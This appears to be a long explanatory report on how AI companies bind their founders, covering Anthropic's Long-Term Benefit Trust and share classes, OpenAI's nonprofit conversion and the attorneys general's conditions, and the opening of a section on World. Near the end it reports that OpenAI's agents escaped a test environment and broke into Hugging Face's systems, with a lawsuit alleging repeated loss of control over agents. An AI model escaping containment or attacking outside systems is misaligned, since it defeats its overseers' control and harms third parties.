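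Anthropic's pledge was precisely worded but still not secure. According to the chapter, shareholders might sue trustees for harming the company, but presumably not for allowing unsafe and profitable decisions. For a breach of that kind, e could be close to zero. *AI Governance*, a commentary by the investment fund Variant, adds that a large enough group of shareholders could rewrite the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. When Variant wrote in 2026, Anthropic had not published how large that group must be.

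### From public statements to irreversible transfers

The same promise can bind a founder more or less tightly depending on its form. A public statement is usually the weakest form because the founder can withdraw it with little risk except to their reputation.

A contract lets the other party sue a founder who breaks a promise, but that party can also release the founder from it. Schelling imagines a house buyer who strengthens his bargaining position by betting a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller can pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. A founder and an investor can likewise rewrite a contract between them, even if the public has come to rely on it. Schelling suggests making the bet with many people, since it might cost too much to bring them all into the negotiation.

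A charter clause binds the company whoever runs it, and directors cannot change it alone. But shareholders usually can, and a founder with most of the votes may need nobody else's agreement. Variant cites a 2024 study by Jens Dammann of all 19 public benefit corporations then trading on US markets, which found that only four required more than a simple majority to weaken their stated mission. A higher threshold can also fail if it covers too few kinds of decision. The Trade Desk, an advertising company, had a two-thirds rule for charter changes, but a Delaware court let it move its legal home to Nevada on a simple majority because the rule did not mention such a move.

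In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) doubt that mission statements in charters will achieve much. Founders cannot describe every future decision in advance, and courts seldom second-guess directors' business judgement.

An independent trust or foundation is stronger because it gives another body votes or a veto. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 77% of the votes in the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk with only 28% of the equity, and its charter forbids it to sell the controlling shares. The strength of this protection depends on who can replace the people in charge. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the deal preserved an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission. The arrangement lasted 25 years, until Unilever spun off its ice cream business as a new company, Magnum, which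 removed the independent directors. The dispute was still in court when Variant wrote.

An irreversible transfer takes away the ability to break the promise, so it does not rely on detection or punishment. Schelling's example is two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes and may have to destroy its usefulness to be sure neither will. A founder who destroys every copy of a network's only upgrade key can no longer use it to change the rules. A transfer to another person is less certain to bind the founder, who may still influence the recipient.

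This order is approximate. A contract that many people can enforce, and that carries a large penalty for breach, may bind a founder more tightly than a trust whose trustees the founder chooses.

### Amoral drift

A promise can also lose its force without any change in wording if the people running a company face steady pressure to put profit first. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift". In their example, a company can make $100 without polluting, or $150 by polluting and causing $60 of damage to others. Shareholders who give that damage more than five-sixths of the weight they give their own money would vote for the clean option.

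Now suppose a bidder who plans to pollute offers $120 for the company. The same shareholders will sell, because each has too few shares to decide the outcome and any who refuse may have to accept a lower price later. The bid therefore succeeds even if most of them would have voted against it. Buying a polluting company to clean it up, however, would lose money, since the buyer would pay $150 for a business that would then be worth $100.

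Hart and Zingales accept that US law has since made such takeovers difficult. They think some drift may remain because many directors believe they have a duty to maximise share value, a belief Hart and Zingales consider mistaken.

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against the wrong people. Both companies limited the power of ordinary shareholders but gave large equity stakes to employees and technology suppliers. These groups, which the chapter calls "superstakeholders," profit from growth and can cripple the company by withdrawing their work or computing capacity. On this account, OpenAI's board was free to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 but could not withstand pressure from Microsoft and from employees whose shares were at risk. An employee share sale in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

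The chapter acknowledges that it is speculating about what happened. OpenAI's employees might also have threatened to leave because they were loyal to Altman or unconvinced by the board's reasons. Still, the argument explains why independence from shareholders is not enough to protect a board. Anthropic has also had ordinary public shareholders since its listing, but a hostile takeover would be difficult because its co-founders hold a majority of the general vote.

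As one remedy, the chapter considers paying employees more shares if the company meets safety goals. Whoever measured safety would have great influence over pay, and some harms might appear decades after a typical three-year award ended. The chapter also considers borrowing on terms that punish a change of mission. The company might have to repay a bond only if it missed its social goals, or a cheap loan might turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission. In the model, such terms raise P and spread the loss to employees and suppliers who own equity. Finding enough investors willing to lend on those terms is difficult.

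### How much flexibility to keep

A promise that nobody can change may turn out to be a mistake. Hart and Zingales warn that entrenching a like-minded board also makes it hard to remove incompetent managers. Precise terms can also become outdated. Variant suggests a charter rule that lets a company deploy its most advanced models only after a named safety evaluation, but an evaluation that is demanding now may be useless in a few years.

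Hart offers a way to compare rigid and flexible terms. A buyer values a product at 20. It usually costs the seller 10 to make, but with probability q it costs 16. With a fixed price of 10, the seller will not trade if the cost is 16. A contract that lets the buyer choose any price from 10 to 16 always permits a trade. When the cost is low, however, the buyer will pay only 10, and the seller may resent missing the other 6 and do worse work. If this costs the buyer a fraction θ of the 6, the fixed price is better for the buyer when

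6θ(1 − q) > 4q.

When θ is one half, the fixed price is better if the chance of a high cost is below about 43%. Hart and two colleagues tested a similar choice on students. Buyers often chose fixed prices, and earned more when they did. The advantage of fixed prices over flexible ones grew when the students could renegotiate. Small trades in a laboratory are weak evidence about founders, but they suggest that strict terms can work well if people can change them by agreement.

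For founders, strict rules make sense where surprises are unlikely, such as in setting the date for handing over a key, while matters such as safety testing call for more discretion. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* similarly recommends that AI companies lock in a clear set of non-negotiable values and leave the rest of their governance more flexible. It also advises setting up a trust early, before powerful investors and managers have a stake in the existing arrangement.

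A founder can also give up control in stages. Schelling describes two people who would each give $1 million to the Red Cross if the other did. If they give in small instalments, neither risks much should the other stop. A founder could transfer votes the same way, and outsiders could watch each step before relying on the next. Variant warns that a staged transfer protects a mission only if the later stages are in writing and hard to reverse.

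A founder's promise could also keep some flexibility by allowing changes with the consent of those who would lose from a breach. In England after 1688, the government could still change the terms of its loans in a crisis, but the Crown needed the agreement of a Parliament that represented the people who had lent the money. This balance did not last, because the Crown lost power in the later eighteenth century and the checks on Parliament weakened with it.

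## How far does Anthropic's trust limit its founders?

In 2023, Anthropic promised to let an independent trust elect most of its directors, but it left open who would control the rest of the company's votes. The founders gained that control when the company listed on the stock market. Investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares in the offering, which was priced at $83 a share on 18 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Just before the offering closed on 20 November, the company issued a special share that gives its seven co-founders a majority of the general shareholder vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can still stop the founders from filling the board with their own choices, but it can outvote them there only with the support of a director whom both sides must accept.

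### The five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock, three of which carry no claim on profits and exist only to assign power.

| Class | Main holders | General shareholder vote | Special rights | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One vote per share, 49.9% in total | None | Yes |
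| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Usually becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Votes on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% | None | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |

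There is only one Class F share, and its number of votes is not fixed. If there are A Class A shares, it casts

(0.501 / 0.499) × A ≈ 1.004A

votes. Anthropic can therefore issue any number of new Class A shares without reducing the founders' majority. At SpaceX, by contrast, the extra votes belong to shares that Elon Musk has to keep.

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish own the founders' company. Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that Benjamin Mann is not among them, although Anthropic acknowledges that people often call him a co-founder.

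The Class E share lets employees vote on specified protections in Anthropic's structure, but not in ordinary elections or on shareholder proposals (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

### Electing the board

The founders' company chooses three of the board's seven members, because its candidates win even if every Class A holder votes against them.

Most accounts describe the other four seats as the trust's, but it has less control over one of them. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that the trust elects three directors outright. It also nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, must consent to that director's appointment or removal.

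Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on the committee that can refuse the trust's nominee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder or group chooses most of the board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. That power therefore helps Amodei to sit on the committee.

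If the trust and the committee cannot agree on a seventh director, the seat stays empty and the board may split three against three. Before the listing, the chief executive broke ties, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the company's charter. If that rule still applies, an empty seat would favour the founders and give them less reason to compromise.

Once in office, though, the seventh director may be fairly independent. The trust cannot remove this person without the committee's consent, and the founders cannot do so with their general votes, which do not apply to the trust's seats.

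### Approving a merger

Under Delaware law, a merger ordinarily needs approval from the board and then from holders of a majority of the votes. At the second stage, the founders' company can block any merger or approve one without the support of any public investor.

The trust has no vote when shareholders decide on a merger, so it can block one only through its three directors on the board. With all seven seats filled, a merger needs the approval of four directors. The three elected by the founders therefore need at least one more vote, from either the seventh director or one of the trust's three. If the seventh director supports a merger that the founders want, the trust's directors cannot stop it.

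Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Ortutay that directors of an ordinary company would breach their duties by refusing an offer far above its market value, even if they distrusted the bidder. His example was Musk's purchase of Twitter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against the price. They don't have to refuse such an offer, however, and no formula determines how much weight the public interest should get.

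The charter in force in October 2026 also required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, including transferring most of the company's shares or a sufficiently capable model. loops suggests this was meant to give the trust time to intervene through its directors.

### What a founder keeps after giving shares away

Each of the seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity in Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares. At the offering price, a founder who fulfilled the pledge would give away shares worth about $15.9 billion and keep about $4 billion.

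A founder who gave away 98% of their shares could still keep one of the seven votes in the company that holds the Class F share. Dario Amodei owned about 2% of Anthropic in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The seven founders have similar holdings, so the four needed to direct the Class F share together own roughly 8% of the company. If those four gave away 80% of their shares, they would own about 1.6% and still direct 50.1% of the general vote.

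A founder who gives away Class A shares normally loses the ordinary votes that go with them, but the recipient can let the founder keep voting the shares. Documents filed with Anthropic's registration statement show that Dario Amodei votes the shares held by two charities, as Rijo reports.

The pledge is therefore a promise about money. It could make the founders less willing to sacrifice safety for profit, because they would keep only a fifth of any gain. But it would also widen the gap between their votes and their equity, a kind of gap that critics of dual-class shares consider dangerous.

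Anthropic has separately put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. These are Class N shares, so they give no one extra votes.

### When the founders disagree or leave

The founders' company votes its share as a majority of its members choose. If they cannot form a majority, the Class F votes follow the split among the Class A votes. A 60–40 split among Class A holders would then be 60–40 overall, and public investors could decide the matter. This is unlikely while all seven founders remain, because seven people cannot tie on a yes-or-no question unless somebody abstains. A tie would be more likely with six members or four.

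The Class F share has no fixed end date. It ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have, for 90 days, been in the company that holds it. If only three remained, any two of them could direct 50.1% of the general vote.

After the Class F share ends, the other shareholders will elect the seats that the founders now control. The board will also split into three groups of similar size, whose members will serve three-year terms. Electing only about a third of the board each year would slow a hostile bidder. KSL connects this with Anthropic's fear that AI could fall into authoritarian hands.

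The trust's share has no expiry date. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. At least the trust would no longer face a group with a permanent majority of the general vote, though it is unclear who would control the nominating committee by then. If the Class T share passed to someone who did not support Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Anthropic says it planned for such events in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

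### From the 2023 design to the listing

In the 2023 design, Anthropic delayed the trust's right to elect three of the five directors. The right probably took effect by early 2025, but the trust's appointees did not become a majority until 14 April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to what was by then a seven-seat board. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, asked whether the trust had elected a majority as promised and answered "Kinda". The trust may have been slow to use its power, so the late majority doesn't show that Anthropic withheld that power.

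The trust's majority on the board lasted only a few weeks. Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's seats, resigned in May, and the seat was still empty on 7 October, according to loops. That left the trust with three of the six directors, and Dario Amodei could break ties.

loops also sets out how shareholders filled the other seats just before the listing. Holders of common shares elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust could elect four directors under the charter, apparently without anyone's consent.

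The listing therefore shifted power to the founders from both investors and the trust. The founders' company gained control of all three seats that the trust does not control, and the nominating committee gained a veto over the trust's fourth seat. The trust may have lost less than this comparison suggests, because it was already party to an unpublished voting agreement that could have restricted its choices.

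In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve the founders' new voting structure. Public investors could read the terms before they bought shares.

Trustees serve one-year terms, and the trustees themselves elect their successors. The trust has five places, of which four had occupants when Anthropic filed its registration statement in October:

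- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October 2026

Shah is the only one of them who was among the first five trustees in 2023.

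### Can shareholders override the trust?

The 2023 design let a supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers, but the threshold was unpublished. Critics worried that an investor could buy enough shares to reach it, remove those powers, install managers who cared only about profit, and sell the shares at a higher price. Amazon's and Google's large stakes made the threshold look easier to reach.

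Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School developed this criticism in a paper that Fortune (2026) covered in June. They argued that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. By Fortune's count, only three companies, including Anthropic, have ever given the guardians of a mission power over investors in a for-profit business. The other two are Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors lost their seats, and OpenAI, whose board lost its fight with Sam Altman.

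The charter in force just before the listing contained no such override. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required consent from the trust and from supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which neither Anthropic nor the trust had published by early October. The trustees' power to refuse a conversion would offer little protection if shareholders could dissolve the trust under that agreement.

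The listing largely prevents outside investors from taking control, which is what critics feared most. An investor who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9% of the general vote, and Class N holders normally have no vote. As long as the Class F share exists, outside investors cannot replace the directors chosen by the founders or pass a general resolution the founders oppose.

However, insiders may be able to get around the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, describes the structure as very difficult to change because several parties have to agree. The two readings are compatible because the founders would need the employees' agreement but might well get it.

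Employees are an important check on the founders, though possibly a weak one, because they work for the founders and often own shares that would gain from faster growth. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, most of the staff sided with him. Anthropic's employees could behave differently if the founders seemed to be abandoning the mission that drew them to the company, but they have not yet faced that choice.

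### Would the trust oppose the founders?

Anthropic defends its seven founders' votes by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The founders' majority protects the company from investors who want quicker profits, while the trustees, who have little financial interest in the result, provide a check. This is a reasonable answer to the pressure that Hart and Zingales call amoral drift, if the trustees are willing and able to resist the founders when they disagree.

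The trustees' independence is hard to judge. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Four of the first five have left, and trustees now elect their successors, so the founders' influence may have faded. But the first trustees chose the people who followed them, and the unpublished trust agreement may contain further rules about selection.

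The trustees' expertise is another concern. Anthropic describes the trust as a body with knowledge of AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but Mowshowitz thinks it looks better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. The current trustees' careers support his view. These trustees may be well qualified to spot a conflict of interest or a reckless financial decision, but less able to judge whether Anthropic has tested a dangerous model properly.

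The trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy. It can advise the company and choose directors, but must act through the board on everything else. Frazier found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires executives to refer the release of a dangerous model to the board.

Suppose Anthropic's executives wanted to release such a model over the trustees' objections. The trustees could ask the three directors they elect to oppose the release, and replace any who refused. But those three could not order a delay or dismiss the chief executive without a fourth vote, which would probably have to come from the seventh director. Gadinis likewise notes that trustees who disagree with the board "may not be able to remove a majority". Replacing directors also takes time, so the company might release the model first.

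The trust's directors have some influence, though less than a majority would give them. Two of them, Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Another, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, is the lead independent director. These positions should help the directors learn of problems early and raise them with executives. The listing may also help. Gadinis expects investors to ask more questions and Anthropic to disclose more in reply.

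As far as is publicly known, the trust has used its power only to appoint directors, and has not removed one or forced management to reverse a decision. It may have influenced decisions in private, or it may not have disagreed seriously with the founders. But the trustees left a seat empty for at least four months when filling it would have restored a majority, which suggests they did not expect to need that majority soon.

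## What does OpenAI's nonprofit still control?

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the directors of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group, and one of the nonprofit's committees can stop the release of a model. The foundation has given up direct management of the business and its claim to the largest profits. Nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the nonprofit's board has publicly tried to overrule management. The directors at the time dismissed the chief executive in November 2023, and most of them lost their seats within a week.

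### From charity to capped profit

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes "all of humanity" as the nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom the state's attorney general represents. The nonprofit's articles of incorporation also irrevocably dedicate its assets to its charitable purpose, a clause that California officials cited to OpenAI in December 2024, according to The Markup's *California is investigating OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company* (2025).

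OpenAI needed more money for computing than it could raise as a charity, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised the public that any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI also said that the nonprofit would govern any AGI the company built.

In 2023 The Economist reported that the cap on investors' returns would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would raise a limit of 100 times the original investment to about 620 times after ten years.

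### Five days in November 2023

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (its president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist). The other three were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair, saying Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four needed nobody else's consent. Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day.

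The directors gave staff few details. The dismissal also put a planned sale of employees' shares in doubt.

Investors pressed the board over the weekend to bring Altman back, and Reuters reported that some were considering a lawsuit. Their legal position was weak because the directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission. But the investors could withhold future funding, and the share sale depended on them. On Sunday Altman came to the office for talks. The talks failed, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive.

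Microsoft then made it much easier for staff to leave. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team there, and the company was willing to hire their colleagues. On Monday most of OpenAI's staff, eventually more than 700 of about 770, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever also signed and said he regretted his part in the dismissal, which left only three directors opposed to the letter's demands.

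Those three could lawfully have refused, but they would then have controlled a company with almost no staff, while Microsoft employed most of its former staff and had a licence to its technology. On the night of 21 November, the three agreed to Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. As concessions to the old board, Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Altman accepted an investigation.

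The law firm WilmerHale finished that investigation in March 2024. It found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board had caused the dismissal, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He rejoined the board that month. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, and Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute exactly what happened. If WilmerHale is right about the cause, the crisis did not test whether the nonprofit could stop a dangerous model. Staff might have been less united against a board that had shown them evidence of danger.

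### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would pay for charitable work in areas such as health care and education. Investors in the two latest funding rounds could reportedly reclaim up to $26.6 billion if OpenAI did not end nonprofit control by certain deadlines.

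Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024, and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California labour, philanthropic and civic groups, petitioned Bonta to intervene. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed course and said the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

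OpenAI announced at the same time that it would remove the profit caps. Altman said the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI companies. That may be true, but investors would have had little reason to object to the caps if they never expected to reach them.

OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025. The table draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), in which a former OpenAI employee and several legal advocates compare the new structure with the old one.

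| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit | The company's own board | The company's board, which the foundation appoints |
| Mission or profit | Mission first | Directors balance the two | Mission alone on safety and security, otherwise a balance |
| Control of AGI | The nonprofit | No role for the nonprofit | No special right for the foundation |
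| Nonprofit's financial claim | Reportedly about 2% of the equity, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly a stake of about $30 billion | 26% of the equity and a warrant |

Whether 26% was a fair exchange for the caps depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Let C be the most that everyone else could have received under the caps, and T the total profit the company ever pays out. Once the caps were reached, the nonprofit would have had T − C. It now has 0.26T. The old terms were better for it if

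T − C > 0.26T, or T > 1.35C.

This leaves out the old 2% stake, the warrant and any dilution from new shares. OpenAI has not published the caps, so outsiders cannot calculate C. Roughly, the foundation gains from the exchange if OpenAI is moderately profitable and loses if it makes the enormous profits that the caps were meant to share.

### What the foundation can do now

The foundation controls the board through its Class N stock, which is separate from its 26% stake. In October 2025 the California Department of Justice (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI that sets out the rights attached to this stock. As long as the foundation holds the stock, it alone appoints the company's directors. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its main assets, or weaken the Class N rights. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate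 switch from nonprofit status*, Aguilar and Bracy (2026), two members of EyesOnOpenAI, point out that the foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board.

The foundation can also remove directors, but it shares that power. According to Not For Private Gain, shareholders can remove them by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the foundation voted a 26% stake against a removal, its opponents would need about 90% of the remaining shares, including those of Microsoft, which held roughly 27% of the company at the conversion. Shareholders could therefore punish a director who put the mission first, but the foundation would choose the replacement.

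The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to make a model safer or halt its release, even if the model meets the company's own risk limits. Ordinarily the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to intervene to stop a release. The memorandum also calls for a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over safety and security matters. A September 2024 board resolution contains the details of the committee's authority, but OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain was written.

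### The attorneys general's conditions

Bonta and Jennings agreed not to object to the conversion in return for about twenty concessions. The main terms of California's memorandum, apart from the foundation's powers, are these:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The safety committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its papers.
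- Within a year, at least one more foundation director had to serve only on the foundation's board.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent, although its board decides who qualifies.
- The company must report publicly each year on progress towards its mission, and its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter.
- The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a material cut in the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California.

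Jennings secured similar conditions on control, the mission and the safety committee, and published them in a statement of no objection instead of a signed agreement. Her office had hired its own financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to study the deal.

The memorandum is more specific than OpenAI's old pledge to publish technology "when applicable". It sets dates, names a San Francisco court to settle disputes, and can end only if both sides agree in writing. Its biggest gap is that the foundation's board may give up the Class N stock. That would probably count as a change of control and so require 21 days' notice to the attorney general, who would have time to act but no veto.

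OpenAI's charter of principles has a similar weakness. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The memorandum requires the company to publish these principles, but Not For Private Gain notes that the promise is missing from the certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

### How independent is the foundation?

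Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so when they use the foundation's power to appoint that board, they are largely reappointing themselves. Not For Private Gain argues that if those directors put the company first, the Class N stock will mainly protect them from big shareholders such as Microsoft. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to fend off a takeover bid from Musk.

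OpenAI says in *Our structure* that overlapping boards avoid "fragmented governance". Directors who serve on both boards may oversee the business better because they know it, but they also have to switch between two duties, sometimes on the same question. The memorandum requires yearly training on those duties, which the company's own compliance chief provides with outside lawyers.

Two directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, serve only on the foundation's board and attend company board meetings without a vote. Kolter chairs the safety committee. Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, joined the board and the committee in September 2026, seven weeks before the memorandum's deadline. The OpenAI Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. He advises a US government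 centre that evaluates AI models, but will recuse himself there from all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI.

Christiano and Kolter may still be in a minority on their committee. In September 2024 its members were Kolter, D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. If all four remain and only Christiano has joined since, three of the five members also sit on the company's board, while Christiano and Kolter do not.

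The foundation has a large financial interest in the company's growth. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If halting a model cut the share price by 10%, the foundation's equity would lose about $14 billion in value, leaving it less to spend on charity. The foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that this rewards speed when the public would benefit from caution. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

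If the foundation sold shares, it would reduce this conflict and still keep its Class N stock. But it would have fewer votes to protect a director other shareholders wanted to remove.

### The coalition's objections

EyesOnOpenAI wanted a cleaner separation between the nonprofit and the company from the start. In July 2025, coalition members argued in CalMatters (2025) that OpenAI should transfer all the nonprofit's assets unrelated to governance, at fair value, to a fully independent charity. OpenAI had already answered the coalition's petition in a letter to Bonta that May, writing that it was complying fully with its legal obligations and that many of the petition's arguments would "collapse under a fair account of the facts" (OpenAI, 2025).

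The coalition returned to Bonta in May 2026 with evidence from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. EyesOnOpenAI (2026) argued that OpenAI might have withheld important facts from Bonta, whose agreement not to object depended on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told his office. The coalition asked him for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of the foundation's independence. It also cited text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives as a reason to ask whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board.

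OpenAI says the nonprofit's board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. That is some evidence that the price was fair, but the advisers worked for the board, whose independence the coalition disputes.

*OpenAI Report Card*, which appears to be the coalition's own work, adds a complaint about business ties. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo owned shares. OpenAI lists D'Angelo as an independent director. Their holdings show why it matters that the company's board judges its own members' independence, though they don't show that the contract was bad. The report card is less reliable on the memorandum, which it says requires the foundation to staff the safety committee properly. The memorandum contains no such requirement.

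A separate charity with its own directors would remove the overlap, but it might still be unable to enforce its decisions. Toner and McCauley were not OpenAI employees in 2023, and they still lost once the staff and Microsoft united against them.

### The listing and California's lawsuit

A stock market listing would give OpenAI many new shareholders with an interest in profit, and would probably force it to disclose more about the warrant and the Class N stock. By July 2026 OpenAI had filed its first paperwork for a listing. In September it ruled out listing that year, and Altman cited the risks of AI, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI was meanwhile seeking up to $20 billion from investors at a valuation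 of $1.25 trillion. It had lowered both figures because investors showed less interest than it expected.

California continued to scrutinize OpenAI after the memorandum, and by July 2026 Bonta's office had confirmed to the coalition that it was investigating the company. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta's office announced a formal investigation into the attack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month.

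On 16 November Bonta sued the foundation and the company. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta states in the complaint that about 700 agents took part in the attack, and that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. He wants a court to order changes, impose penalties of $2,500 per violation and make OpenAI surrender any profits from the alleged practices. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (*California sues OpenAI,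 seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

The suit relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which also apply to companies that no charity controls. The foundation's power to halt a release could not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI was still testing the experimental models involved. But the foundation's safety committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so the case may reveal what the committee knew about those tests.

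## Have founders kept their promises to hand over networks and protocols?

The founders of World and Bittensor promised that no single company or person would control their networks, and Anthropic promised something similar about the Model Context Protocol (MCP). These promises go further than the ones Anthropic and OpenAI made about their own companies, which concern who chooses the directors. None of the three has been fully kept. World's founders moved patents and code to a foundation, but their company still runs much of the network. A leading developer on Bittensor left in April 2026, saying that a co-founder still controlled the network, which the co-founder denies. Anthropic gave MCP a neutral legal home, but a small group with close ties to Anthropic still makes the final decisions on its technical rules.

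### World

Sam Altman, Alex Blania and Max Novendstern founded World under the name Worldcoin. To enrol, a person looks into the Orb, a device that photographs the face and eyes. According to World (2025), the images let the network tell people apart without identifying them, so it can give each person a single credential, called a World ID. In some countries people also receive WLD, the network's token.

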